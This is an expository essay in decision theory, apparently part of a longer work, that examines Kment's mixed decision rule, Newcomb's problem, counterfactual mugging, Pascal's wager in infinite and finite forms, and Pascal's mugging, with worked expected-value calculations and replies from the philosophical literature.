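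Kment's solution is to hold fixed every fact that the person is certain her decision does not affect, and to evaluate each option on the assumption that these facts permit it. One of these facts is that the past and the laws allow P to be true only if her arm stays down. On the assumption that she is permitted to raise her arm, P is therefore false and raising it loses her $1, while on the assumption that she is permitted to keep it down, P is true and keeping it down wins her $1.

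The result is a mixture of the two decision theories. Let d be her credence that facts beyond her influence already determine her choice, given that they permit option A. Then:

Value of A = d × (evidential value of A if her choice is determined) + (1 − d) × (causal value of A if it is not)

Unlike rules (1) and (2), Kment's formula lets a person who is unsure about determinism weigh each possibility by her credence in it.

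The formula also changes the advice in Newcomb's problem, where a slight suspicion of determinism would turn a two-boxer into a one-boxer. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the chooser starts with a credence of one half that the million is there. If she is certain that nothing determines her choice, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that something does, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. Because the second difference is so much larger, taking one box is better if d exceeds 1 in 980. If she considers herself equally likely to make either choice and has a credence of only 1% that her choice is determined, d is about 0.5%, which is above that threshold.

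Critics may also find the change in Kment's recommendation too sudden. On his theory, the chooser should take both boxes if she is certain that the past makes one of her options 99.99% likely but leaves the other possible, and only one box if she becomes certain that the past makes one of them inevitable. Kment accepts this jump. He argues that once she is certain of determinism, assuming that an option is possible amounts to assuming that she will take it, so her credence about the million changes just as suddenly.

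Others have tried to solve the problem with smaller changes. James Joyce argues that someone whose act is already determined does not face a real choice, so she should consider only the possibility that the past leaves both options open. Kment objects with a bet on determinism, offered to someone who is nearly certain it is true. Betting on determinism wins $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1 million if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to recommend betting against determinism, because it considers only the case where determinism is false, and there that bet wins $1 instead of nothing.

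Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that an agent ignore any result that she is certain would break the laws of nature if it followed from her act. This handles Ahmed's bet on the past, but Kment adds a coin tossed yesterday, which she is 60% confident landed tails. Raising her arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. P is false if she raises her arm and true if she doesn't, so she has a 40% chance of winning if she raises it and a 60% chance if she keeps it down. Their proposal still favours raising it, because winning and losing are both lawful results of either act.

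Ahmed's bet damages rules (1) and (2) most. No chance process produced P and its truth was settled yesterday, so under both rules none of the four payoffs counts, and she has no reason to prefer winning a dollar to losing one. Rule (3) recommends the sure loss if applying it means holding P fixed and comparing the options. A defender of rule (3) can adopt Kment's repair, in which influence still has a role in deciding which facts to hold fixed. But the repaired rule no longer supports taking both boxes for anyone who takes determinism seriously.

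### Paying for a coin that has already lost

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a blog post by Vladimir Nesov, describes a case in which you know how the settled fact turned out, unlike the people in Newcomb's problem and Ahmed's bet. A perfectly honest stranger who can predict people's choices has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he asks you for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. You will get nothing for paying, and he will not be back.

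Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A causal decision theorist would have signed a contract to pay if she could, just as she would have arranged to be a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor examined her. But now the coin has landed tails, and paying leaves her $100 poorer.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box was evidence that the million was there, but here the person already knows that she will not receive the $10,000, so paying cannot be evidence that she will. "Updateless" decision theory recommends paying, because it chooses the policy that looked best by the probabilities she had before she learned the result. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people should also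 pay if the stranger makes such offers regularly. But paying could then improve their chances in later rounds, which even a causal theorist would count as a reason to pay.

A symmetrical version makes paying look better. Suppose the stranger asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay gain $9,900 however the coin lands, and people who never pay gain nothing. But this does not settle the original case. In the symmetrical game, someone who pays on tails has evidence that she would also have paid on heads and will therefore receive the $10,000. Evidential decision theory can therefore recommend paying in the symmetrical game and refusing in the original.

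Someone who refuses can explain why without the chance restriction, because she knows the coin landed tails, so her credence in heads is zero and ordinary expected value already gives the $10,000 no weight. Rule (1) differs from ordinary expected value only while the coin has landed and she has not seen it. Suppose the stranger covers the coin and asks her to commit now to paying or refusing if it landed tails. Committing to pay is worth $4,950 by ordinary expected value, but under rule (1), neither the possible gain nor the possible loss counts. The original case is therefore hard because she knows the result, not merely because the coin has landed.

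Rule (3) supports refusing, because paying cannot bring about a reward that depended on heads. Defenders of paying reply that she is choosing a policy, and that the stranger's prediction would have depended on that policy.

### Replacing the coin with a digit of pi

In another version, the stranger calculates a remote digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. If the digit is even, he asks for $100. If it is odd, he gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid him had it been even. He reports that the digit is even. Unlike the coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could never have been odd, so there was never any chance of receiving the $10,000. Anyone who thinks chance and ignorance should be treated differently has a reason to pay in the first version and refuse in this one.

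*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the coin and digit cases should be treated alike. Suppose an AI system that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a second program that can. The stranger will approach the second program, and the first will receive any gains and bear any losses. The first program only has to decide whether the second should pay when asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the first program gives each possibility a probability of one half, the bet has an expected value of $4,950, the same as with the coin.

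The second program takes a different approach. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* argues that an agent should pay if it cannot calculate the digit, but refuse if the digit is as obvious to it as 1 = 1. Yet the less capable agent would want to build a more capable one that pays. A successor that refuses abandons the policy its designer had good reason to give it.

A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* extends the case by replacing the digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, then with the smallest non-negative integer, and finally with 0. Hardly anyone would pay $100 because of what a stranger would have done if 0 had been odd, so anyone who would pay in the pi case has to explain where to stop. One answer is that nobody was ever uncertain whether 0 is even, so a policy of paying never had a positive expected value. But people differ in what they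 find obvious, so this answer implies that a good mathematician might reasonably refuse in a case where a poor one should pay.

It is also unclear what the stranger is supposed to predict. In a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, the person checks the digit herself before deciding. If the digit is in fact odd, the stranger has to work out what she would have done after correctly calculating that it was even, which is impossible. He could instead predict what she would do if he falsely told her it was even, but that works only if she takes his word for it. A coin doesn't raise this problem, because he only has to imagine it landing the other way up.

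The value of the policy also depends on how the stranger chose his question. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out that if he asks about the first digit of a huge number built from repeated exponents, small digits are more likely than large ones, by Benford's law. An odd first digit then has a probability of about 61%, and the policy of paying is worth about $6,050. If he looked for a question whose answer would let him collect $100, the policy was never worth anything. Someone who knows only that the stranger asked about a digit of pi has to consider how he chose that digit.

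Chance comes back in if the stranger chose the digit's position by drawing a number at random. He could then have drawn a position with an odd digit, so the reward was a real possibility even though no digit of pi could have been different. Under rule (2), the person could treat this draw like the coin, but would treat the same digit differently if the stranger had simply picked its position.

Someone could reasonably use rule (2) to decide whether to honour a policy that has already lost, doing so only if chance could have made it win. That is more plausible than using the rule to ignore a bet on an unknown digit. But it gives no reason to reject the policy in advance, when a person who thinks odd and even are equally likely can expect to gain $4,950 from either the digit or the coin.

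## Pascal's wager: God's existence treated as a coin toss

Someone who bets on a digit of pi can eventually calculate it and find out who won. Pascal held in the *Pensées* that reasoning could not show whether God exists, but he still described the question as a game of heads or tails. His description uses the future tense, as if the coin had yet to land, both in translation and in the French text given in *Pari de Pascal* ("il arrivera croix").

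### An interrupted game

Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, traces the argument to a gambling problem that Pascal discussed in 1654 with the mathematician Pierre de Fermat. Two players have to stop a game before either has won, and they want to divide the stakes fairly. Suppose each has staked $32 on a series of fair coin tosses, and the first to win three tosses takes everything. When they stop, one player leads by two to one. If she won the next toss, she would take all $64. If she lost it, the players would be level and her fair share would be $32. Her fair share now is therefore (0.5 × $64) + (0.5 × $32) = $48.

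Pascal's word for a fair division of the stakes in an unfinished game was *parti*. If a player is offered his fair share, it is equally reasonable to take the money and to play on. Thirouin thinks Pascal pictures his reader as someone deciding whether to leave a game that has already begun. When the prize is infinite, no finite sum would be a fair price for leaving, so the only reasonable choice is to keep playing. Pascal is referring to this lack of a fair price when he writes "cela ôte tout parti", or "that removes any *parti*". The 1910 translation, "It is all divided", loses this meaning.

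In the gamblers' game, the missing tosses haven't happened yet. But $48 would be just as fair if somebody in the next room had already tossed the coin and told nobody the result. Pascal's method of division therefore works even when the outcome is already fixed.

An imaginary critic in the *Pensées* objects that the right course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies that this is impossible because the reader is already "embarked". Someone who never makes up her mind about God misses the reward just as surely as someone who decides against him. Someone who leaves the reward out of her calculation because no chance process is involved also misses it. She still has to live one way or the other, and she has only the sacrifices of a religious life to weigh.

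### From three lives to an infinite number

Pascal starts with small prizes. The stake is one life, roughly the pleasures a believer gives up. If winning and losing are equally likely, a prize of two lives has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the stake, so the reader may bet or not. A prize of three lives has an expected value of 1.5, so refusing would be imprudent. Pascal then considers worse odds. With one chance of winning and 999 of losing, the prize would have to be more than 1,000 lives for the bet to be worth more than the stake. An infinite prize is big enough for any finite number of losing chances, so the reader does not have to agree that winning and losing are equally likely.

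The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the argument in modern form, where p is the reader's credence that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ | pf₂ + (1 − p)f₃ |

The top row comes to ∞ for any p above zero, because adding or subtracting something finite makes no difference to an infinite total.

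Pascal also has arguments that don't need probabilities. Before the calculation, he claims that a person who bets on God gains everything if she wins and loses nothing if she doesn't. Betting on God would then be like betting on heads with the magician's coin in the version where heads earned an extra dollar either way. The critic answers that he may be staking too much, and Pascal replies with the calculation. At the end of the passage, he claims that believers become honest, humble and generous, and so do better in this life too. If that were true, betting on God would be the better choice whether or not he exists, and nobody would need to argue about chance or credence. But a reader who would miss what Pascal calls "poisonous pleasures" has no reason to accept that claim.

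### A wager without infinity

Infinite rewards cause problems in decision theory whether or not the outcome is settled. A finite version of the wager separates the two issues. Suppose a religious life costs 10 units of well-being, God would reward it with 1,000,000 units, and the reader's credence in God is 1 in 1,000. Betting on God then has an expected value of

(0.001 × 1,000,000) − 10 = 990

and betting against God is worth 0. A lottery ticket with the same price, odds and prize would also be worth 990. Anyone who objects to Pascal's argument because no coin decides whether God exists should object just as much to this version. Someone who objects only to infinite utilities has no complaint about it.

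Hájek and Jackson point out that a finite reward could be enough for Pascal's purpose. His audience is finite, so there is a lowest credence among the readers who have any credence in God. If it is one in a billion, a reward of more than 10 billion units would outweigh a loss of 10 units for all of them. Other defenders of finite wagers make weaker claims. According to Hájek and Jackson, Michael Rota argues that people should bet on Christianity if their credence in it is at least one half.

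### What the rules about chance and influence exclude

Under rule (1), which ignores payoffs that depend on settled facts, the 1,000,000 units do not count. The reward would come in the future, but whether God exists to give it is already settled. As the infection example showed, patients who followed the same rule would refuse tests and cures.

Rule (2) excludes the reward because no chance process decided whether God exists. But people sensibly act on many facts that weren't decided by chance. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and concluded that the atmosphere was safe. The answer depended on the laws of nature, which nobody supposes were decided by chance. Under rule (2), the possible destruction of all life would have given the physicists no reason to check, even while they were unsure.

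The reward counts under rule (3), the rule about influence, because the bettor's choice decides whether she gets it if God exists. The same was true of the covered coin. This assumes that God rewards people for believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions J. L. Mackie's suggestion that God might reward only people he chose in advance, whatever they do. Rule (3) would then exclude the reward, as it did in Calvin's case.

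People also have limited influence over their own beliefs. The critic complains that he is "so made that I cannot believe", and Pascal advises him to do what believers do, such as taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. This might not work. If the critic has a credence of 0.6 that it will, the finite wager is worth (0.6 × 1,000) − 10 = 590 to him. The wager is less attractive because he is unsure whether habit will produce belief, which has nothing to do with whether God's existence is settled.

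### Can anyone bet by believing?

Holcomb (1994), in *To Bet the Impossible Bet*, objected that the wager is not really a bet. Oppy (1996), in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, quotes him as writing that a bet is "genuine only if there is a chance of success". Holcomb's condition differs from the chance restriction because it doesn't require a physical chance process. He thinks the wager confuses what people bet with what they bet on, since believing and not believing play both roles, and that nobody could win such a bet.

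Holcomb supports this with an example about rain. Suppose that carrying an umbrella in the rain brought an infinite reward. People should then carry umbrellas, but the reward would be no reason to believe that it was raining. Similarly, an infinite reward for believers is no reason to believe that God exists. Yet Pascal recommends believing that God exists, so Holcomb concludes that the argument contradicts itself.

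Oppy finds no contradiction. The size of the reward is not evidence that God exists, but it can still make believing worthwhile. He imagines a race between two horses, with a huge prize for anyone who predicts the winner and no penalty for being wrong. Someone who predicts that the first horse will win is using her prediction to bet on the horse, not betting on the prediction itself. The same would be true if the prize went to people who believed that the first horse would win, perhaps after studying its record. In the same way, Oppy argues, a believer bets on God's existence by believing in it.

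The race in this example need not be in the future. If the organisers had held it last week and kept the result secret, people could still enter the same predictions and win the same prize. So if Holcomb's "chance of success" means only that the bettor might win, it supports neither rule (1) nor rule (2).

Holcomb also held that if the wager were a possible bet, it would be a good one. Oppy disagrees because it may be unclear what probability to use, God might reward everybody, and there might be other gods. He adds that once infinite utilities are allowed, every action seems to have infinite utility.

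### A probability with nothing behind it

Pascal's talk of "equal risk" suggests a credence of one half in God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Ian Hacking called this "a monstrous premiss", and it points out that a lottery ticket will either win or lose, but that doesn't give each result a probability of one half. Peirce's man with the two packs of cards also had eternity at stake, but he knew how many red cards were in each pack, while Pascal's reader has no such information about God.

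She might therefore have no credence to use in the calculation, as with the magician's coin. Oppy argues that she can't justify the bet on God by noting that nearly every number between 0 and 1 is above zero and that any credence above zero favours it. That would treat having no evidence as evidence that all the numbers are equally good. Someone with no evidence has no more reason to trust "nearly all the numbers" than to trust any one of them.

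But Oppy doubts that many of Pascal's readers are in this position. Atheists point to the suffering in the world, the weakness of the arguments for God and the success of explanations that leave him out. These are reasons for a low credence, and someone who has them is not completely ignorant.

A less extreme possibility is that her credence covers a range. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting Vaguely to Pascal's Wager*, notes that Pascal's argument should work for every probability function except those of strict atheists, who give God's existence a probability of zero. These functions could belong to different people, or they could be different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. If her range includes zero, one of her functions is a strict atheist's, so Pascal's argument does not show that she must bet on God.

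In the finite wager, betting on God means giving up 10 units of value, which is worthwhile only if the credence that God exists is above 1 in 100,000. Whether the bet is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the range of credences.

| Range of credence in God | Expected gain from betting on God |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 90 to 9,990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | −9 to 9,990 |
| 0 to 1 in 100 | −10 to 9,990 |

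In the top row, betting on God is the better choice at every credence in the range, so the reader can decide without knowing which credence is right. In the other two rows, the better choice changes across the range. If the reward were infinite, betting would be better throughout the middle row, and the choice would depend on the credence only in the bottom row. A vague probability is therefore not a sufficient reason to ignore a payoff, and anyone applying a sensible version of rule (4), the rule about evidence, has to check whether the vagueness affects the decision.

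Hájek and Jackson describe a reply by Susanna Rinard, who argues that if God's existence and nonexistence are both possible, a reasonable person's range should not include zero, because only impossible things deserve a credence of zero. Most philosophers of religion would reject her starting point, since they think God's existence is either necessary or impossible. Her rule about zero also has difficulty with ordinary physics, because a radium atom could decay at exactly noon, but the standard theory gives that event a probability of zero. Hájek and Jackson note that someone could obey the rule by starting the range at an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. That might still be low enough to cancel an infinite reward.

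### Gods who reward other things

In 1746, the French philosopher Denis Diderot observed that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Philosophers have since invented many more gods to make the same point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Cargile suggested in 1966 that for each real number there might be a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. Oppy imagines a god who rewards only people whose favourite number is 17, and a Perverse God who gives an infinite reward to everyone who believes in no god at all. If a reader has any ordinary positive credence in the Perverse God, unbelief has infinite expected utility too.

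In the finite wager, the result depends on the reader's credence in each god and the reward each would give. Suppose the Perverse God would also give 1,000,000 units. Believing in Pascal's God is still worth 990. If the reader's credence in the Perverse God is 1 in 1,000, the same as for Pascal's God, unbelief is worth 1,000, which is better by the 10 units lost by living a religious life. If it is 1 in 10,000, unbelief is worth only 100, so belief is better.

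Pascal's defenders have therefore looked for reasons to consider his God more probable. Jeff Jordan dismisses some of the invented gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger borrow from science the practice of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. They think an absolutely perfect God is simpler than a god with a special interest in the number 17, because perfection already implies his other qualities. James Franklin points out that Pascal was writing for worldly men in Paris in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replies that these men knew about Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the pagans of Greece and Rome, and could easily have thought of further religions.

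Oppy thinks atheists and agnostics have about as little reason to believe in Pascal's God as in many other gods. He accepts that Christians may have good reasons to tell these gods apart, but Pascal was not trying to persuade Christians.

This dispute is about evidence. Pascal offered the wager to people who could not settle by reasoning whether God exists, but they would still have to reason to choose between gods. Rules (1) and (2) don't help them choose, because neither gives any weight to the promises of an established religion or to those of a god invented for a philosophy article. Rule (4) can distinguish between the two, because testimony, tradition or argument may support one promise while nothing supports the other.

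With infinite rewards, however, these differences in probability do not affect the standard calculation. A credence of one in a trillion in the god who likes 17 would give the same infinite expected utility as a credence of one half in Pascal's God. Even if a few historical arguments made one god a thousand times as probable as another, the expected utilities would still be equal.

### Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe

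A similar problem arises if the reader adds a genuine chance process to the wager. Suppose she tosses a fair coin, and bets on God if it lands heads and against him if it lands tails. Let f be the finite expected utility of betting against God. The expected utility of tossing the coin is

(½ × ∞) + (½ × f) = ∞

which is the same as that of betting on God outright. She could instead buy a ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and bet on God only if hers wins. That has infinite expected utility too. Antony Duff made this objection in 1986, and Hájek developed it in 2003. Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, quotes Duff as calling the reasoning "a reductio ad absurdum of the Wager".

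The same problem arises without the coin or the lottery. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger. There is some small probability that she will come to believe in God anyway, so getting the hamburger has infinite expected utility. So does spending her life trying not to believe, because she might fail. Pascal's premises may all be true, but they do not give her a reason to go to mass rather than get a hamburger.

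Letting a real coin toss decide whether to bet on God makes Pascal's advice less definite, because the reward is infinite, though someone attracted to rule (2) might have hoped it would make the wager more respectable. In the finite wager, betting on God outright is clearly the best of three options. It is worth 990, while letting a fair coin decide is worth ½ × 990 = 495 and letting the million-ticket lottery decide is worth about a thousandth of a unit.

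Monton answers that if the coin lands tails, the coin-tosser is an unbeliever again, with no prospect of the reward from that toss. Whatever made it reasonable to toss the coin before makes it reasonable to toss it again, and if she keeps tossing, it will eventually land heads with probability 1. If she follows her own reasoning, she will therefore end up betting on God.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Robertson replied that the wagerer could make each attempt less likely to succeed than the last. She rolls a four-sided die, then one with nine sides, then 16, 25 and so on, and bets on God if any of them lands on 1. The probability that none does is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × …, which approaches one half, so she could roll dice forever and never bet on God. Kenny Easwaran and Monton responded that even this strategy would eventually lead to belief if she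 made more rolls than there are whole numbers, packed into a continuous stretch of time. They accept that nobody could do this, but argue that real people should do what an ideal dice-roller would end up doing. Someone who is happy to toss a coin once may not see why she should copy the ideal dice-roller.

Rejecting Pascal's premises is also a hard way to avoid the problem. Suppose the reader thinks there is only a one-in-a-million probability that Pascal described her situation correctly. If he did, everything she could do has infinite expected utility, and since a millionth of infinity is still infinite, the same is true after she allows for her doubt. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge". If she also has some credence in an infinite punishment, her calculation may contain ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and then she cannot rank her options at all.

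### Ranking chances of an infinite reward

One repair is to add a rule for ties. Schlesinger proposed that when options have infinite expected utility, people should choose the one most likely to bring the reward. Betting on God outright is then better than tossing a coin to decide whether to bet, and it is better to bet on a more probable god than a less probable one. The rule is sensible, but it isn't part of expected utility theory, so it needs its own justification. Hájek and Jackson describe a case by Jackson and Andrew Rogers that makes the rule attractive. Given a choice between a 0.1 and a 0.9 probability of an infinite good, everybody would take 0.9.

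Paul Bartha changes the calculation instead. Hájek and Jackson give his basic quantity as

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

where A and B are the options to compare and Z is a third option that serves as a base point. In the finite wager, let A be tossing the coin, B betting on God outright and Z betting against God. The ratio is (495 − 0) / (990 − 0) = ½, so the coin toss is half as good as the outright bet. It would still be half as good if the reward were a billion times larger. Bartha's theory keeps such comparisons when the reward is infinite, and ranks the outright bet above the coin toss. The cost is that people have to replace the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility with one that compares options relative to a base point.

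Bartha applies this to the many gods by having the reader revise her credences in rounds. In each round, a god's probability goes up or down according to how good a bet that god appeared to be in the round before. He counts a set of credences as suitable for making a decision only if this process would leave it unchanged, and shows that some sets favourable to Pascal pass this test. But this lets the attraction of a reward affect the reader's credence that she will get it, even though a promise's generosity doesn't make it more believable.

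*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) calculates expected value in the usual way, by multiplying and adding, but uses the surreal numbers. These were devised by John Conway and include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as all the ordinary ones. The infinite number ω is larger than every ordinary number but obeys the familiar rules of arithmetic, so half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is 0. If salvation is worth ω and the reader's credence in God is p, betting on God outright is worth about pω, while tossing a coin to decide whether to bet is worth about ½pω, so the outright bet is better.

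They also work through an example with three gods. Zeus gives his followers an infinite reward and everyone else an infinite punishment. Athena rewards everybody. Apollo rewards atheists and punishes everyone else. If there is no god, any life is worth 100.

| Credence in Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god | Value of following Zeus | Value of atheism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
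| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

A reader with the credences in the top row should follow Zeus, and one with those in the bottom row should be an atheist. The infinite rewards no longer make all the options equal, but the best choice also depends on the credences. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager makes mathematical sense, but that it cannot get around the evidence in the way Pascal hoped.

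Chen and Rubio defend using an infinite reward against the objection that a finite one would give similar results with simpler mathematics. In their example, Theresa has a credence of 0.6 in Odin and 0.4 in Ra, and believes that each would give his own followers a reward worth ω. Her utility goes up by the same amount with every dollar, but no sum of money would persuade her to switch to Ra, because the difference in expected reward, 0.2ω, is greater than any finite amount. If the reward were finite, some sum would be enough. People who value salvation as Theresa does may be rare, but their preferences don't seem confused.

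The repair also requires changes to Pascal's theology. He wrote that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and Hájek takes this to mean that nothing could be better than salvation. If utilities are surreal numbers, salvation plus an apple is better than salvation alone. Chen and Rubio accept this. Jackson and Rogers would also rather give up the claim that salvation is the best possible thing than be indifferent between a 0.1 and a 0.9 probability of it.

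It also follows that some infinities are greater than others. If Apollo's reward belonged to a high enough order of infinity, the reader in the top row should become an atheist, even though she thinks Zeus is five times as probable as Apollo. Whoever described the largest reward would then persuade her, unless her credence in that reward were infinitesimal.

If readers can have infinitesimal credences, they can have one in Pascal's God. Pascal excluded this by assuming a finite number of losing chances, but a reader who thought there were infinitely many possible gods might reject that assumption. If her credence in his God were 1/ω and the reward were worth ω, its expected value would be (1/ω) × ω = 1, and she would not stake 10 on it.

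## Huge promises and tiny probabilities

A lottery ticket and a stranger's promise can look like the same bet. Suppose a sponsor gives away $10 million in a lottery with a million tickets at $1 each. A stranger asks for $1 and promises to return tomorrow with $10 million. If the person he asks has a credence of one in a million that he will keep his promise, each bet costs $1 and has an expected payout of $10.

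Raising the prize changes the probability of winning only in the stranger's bet. If the lottery's sponsor raises the prize to $10 billion, a ticket still has one chance in a million, because the number of tickets has not changed. But if the stranger promises $10 billion, he is harder to believe, because hardly anyone has that much money to give away, and a liar can promise $10 billion as easily as $10 million. Unlike the lottery's probability, which comes from a known draw, the probability that the stranger will pay is only a judgement about him, and the size of his promise is part of the evidence.

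### Laplace's witness

Laplace used this idea against Pascal's wager, in a chapter on testimony. He starts with a number drawn from an urn of 1,000. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says it was 79. If he has no favourite number when he lies, the probability that he is right is 9/10, although 79 had only one chance in a thousand before he spoke. A liar would have 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, which exactly makes up for the low starting probability.

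The answer changes if the witness has a motive. Perhaps he has a large stake on 79, and would name it one time in nine when he lies. The probability that he is right then falls to 7.5%. It falls further if he always tells the same lie. Let the urn contain the numbers from 1 to n, and suppose that the witness announces the highest. He is truthful nine times in ten, and otherwise he names the highest number whenever it did not come up. He correctly announces it with probability (1/n) × 0.9 and falsely announces it with probability ((n − 1)/n) × 0.1, so the probability that he is right is

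0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(n − 1))

Now suppose that a ticket pays $n if the highest number really did come up.

| Numbers in the urn | Probability that the witness is right | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 100 | 8.3% | $8.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.89% | $8.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0009% | just under $9 |

The expected payout works out at 9n/(n + 8) dollars, which never reaches $9 however large n is.

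In Laplace's reply to Pascal, the numbers in the urn stand for possible numbers of happy lives, and the witnesses are people who say that God has promised an infinity of them. A liar has every reason to promise as much as possible, and Laplace supposes that a liar would name the highest number, n, half the time. If a witness lies one time in ten, the expected number of lives stays below 18. As n grows, the probability of the promise shrinks towards zero, and Laplace concludes that "infinity would disappear from the product".

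This limit depends on both the witness's motive to exaggerate and the starting probability of 1/n. A witness with no favourite number would be right nine times in ten however many numbers there were, so his report would make the ticket worth $0.9n, which has no limit. The interested witness's report multiplies the odds on the highest number by nine, whatever those odds were. Suppose a reader began by giving a promised afterlife a probability of one in a million, however long it was. The witness would raise that to about nine in a million, and a longer promise would always be worth more. Laplace gets his result because the probability of drawing the top number from the urn is inversely proportional to that number. He gives no separate reason to think that the probability of an afterlife falls with its length in the same way.

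More witnesses help much less if they would all tell the same lie. In another of Laplace's examples, someone draws one number from 100, and two witnesses both say that it was 2. One tells the truth nine times in ten, the other seven times in ten. If a lying witness is equally likely to name any of the wrong numbers, the probability that the number was 2 is 2,079/2,080. If both would always say 2 when lying, the probability is only 17.5%.

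### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a case like this with a finite reward and called it "Pascal's mugging". Nick Bostrom later wrote a version for a philosophy journal. In Yudkowsky's retelling, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a stranger claims to be running this world as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex of simulated people for $5. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros. Anyone who would pay $5 to save one life should apparently pay the stranger too, unless her credence in his story is below one in a googolplex.

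It is hard to justify a credence that low. One common approach makes a hypothesis half as probable for every extra bit of information needed to describe it, so one that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. This might be enough to offset a promise to save a googol lives, because describing the stranger's universe could take the 332 bits needed to bring the probability down to one in a googol. It isn't enough for a googolplex, which would need roughly a googol bits but can be defined in a short sentence. The size of a promise can therefore grow much faster than the length of its description. If there is no limit on how much good an action might do, less and less likely stories then contribute more and more to its expected value, and the sum does not converge. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's version doesn't have this problem, because its mugger offers a quintillion happy days, and a credence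 below one in a quintillion is not hard to defend.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a promise in proportion to the number of people it affects. Out of a googolplex of people, only a handful can decide what happens to all the rest, so anyone's starting credence that she is one of them should be about one in a googolplex. The argument about the urn lacked a reason of this kind.

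Yudkowsky worries that no evidence could then persuade the person with the $5. He imagines the stranger tearing a fiery gap in the sky while she calmly repeats that the offer is too improbable to believe. To reach even odds she would need about a googol bits of evidence, far more than her senses could ever take in. Laplace thought that careful observers, with enough other witnesses, could come to believe that a hundred dice had all landed on the same face, which has a probability of about one in 10⁷⁷. No evidence could make someone believe an event with a probability of one in a googolplex, because the observer's brain is always more likely to have malfunctioned.

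The penalty could also interfere with science. In Yudkowsky's example, a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, which would give the people alive now enormous leverage. Because of the penalty, her colleague has to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

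But a tiny credence can still affect what someone does. Let N be the number of lives on offer, and suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if not. Seeing it raises her credence from 1/N to about a billion/N. Multiplying by N gives about a billion expected lives saved, so she should pay. That figure would be the same if the promise were twice as large. Her willingness to pay now depends only on the strength of the evidence, just as the ticket on the highest number was worth almost $9 because the witness's report multiplied the odds by nine.

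Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, since she hands over $5 while almost certain that it will do nothing. If he saw the sky open, he would rather conclude that his original credence had been a mistake. He also thinks a leverage penalty is not enough by itself. If the penalty is exactly 1/N, $5 still buys one expected life on the stranger's unsupported word, which is a bargain, and she could haggle him down to a penny for N/500 lives. He therefore adds the complexity penalty too.

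Another reply is that the stranger might do as much harm as good. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that his words do not favour his own story enough over rival stories, such as that he is an evil tempter. Yudkowsky doubts that the good and bad possibilities would cancel exactly, and with so many lives at stake, the slightest imbalance would decide the choice. The paper proposes an axiom that probability times utility must always stay below some fixed limit. The axiom would stop the mugging, but it only states what a penalty should achieve. Unlike Hanson's argument, it offers no reason to think the penalized probabilities are correct.

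### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

A simpler policy is to keep the mugger's probability as it is but ignore it because it is so small. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues for treating very small probabilities as zero whatever the payoff. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the idea to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later set the threshold at one in ten thousand, according to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen.

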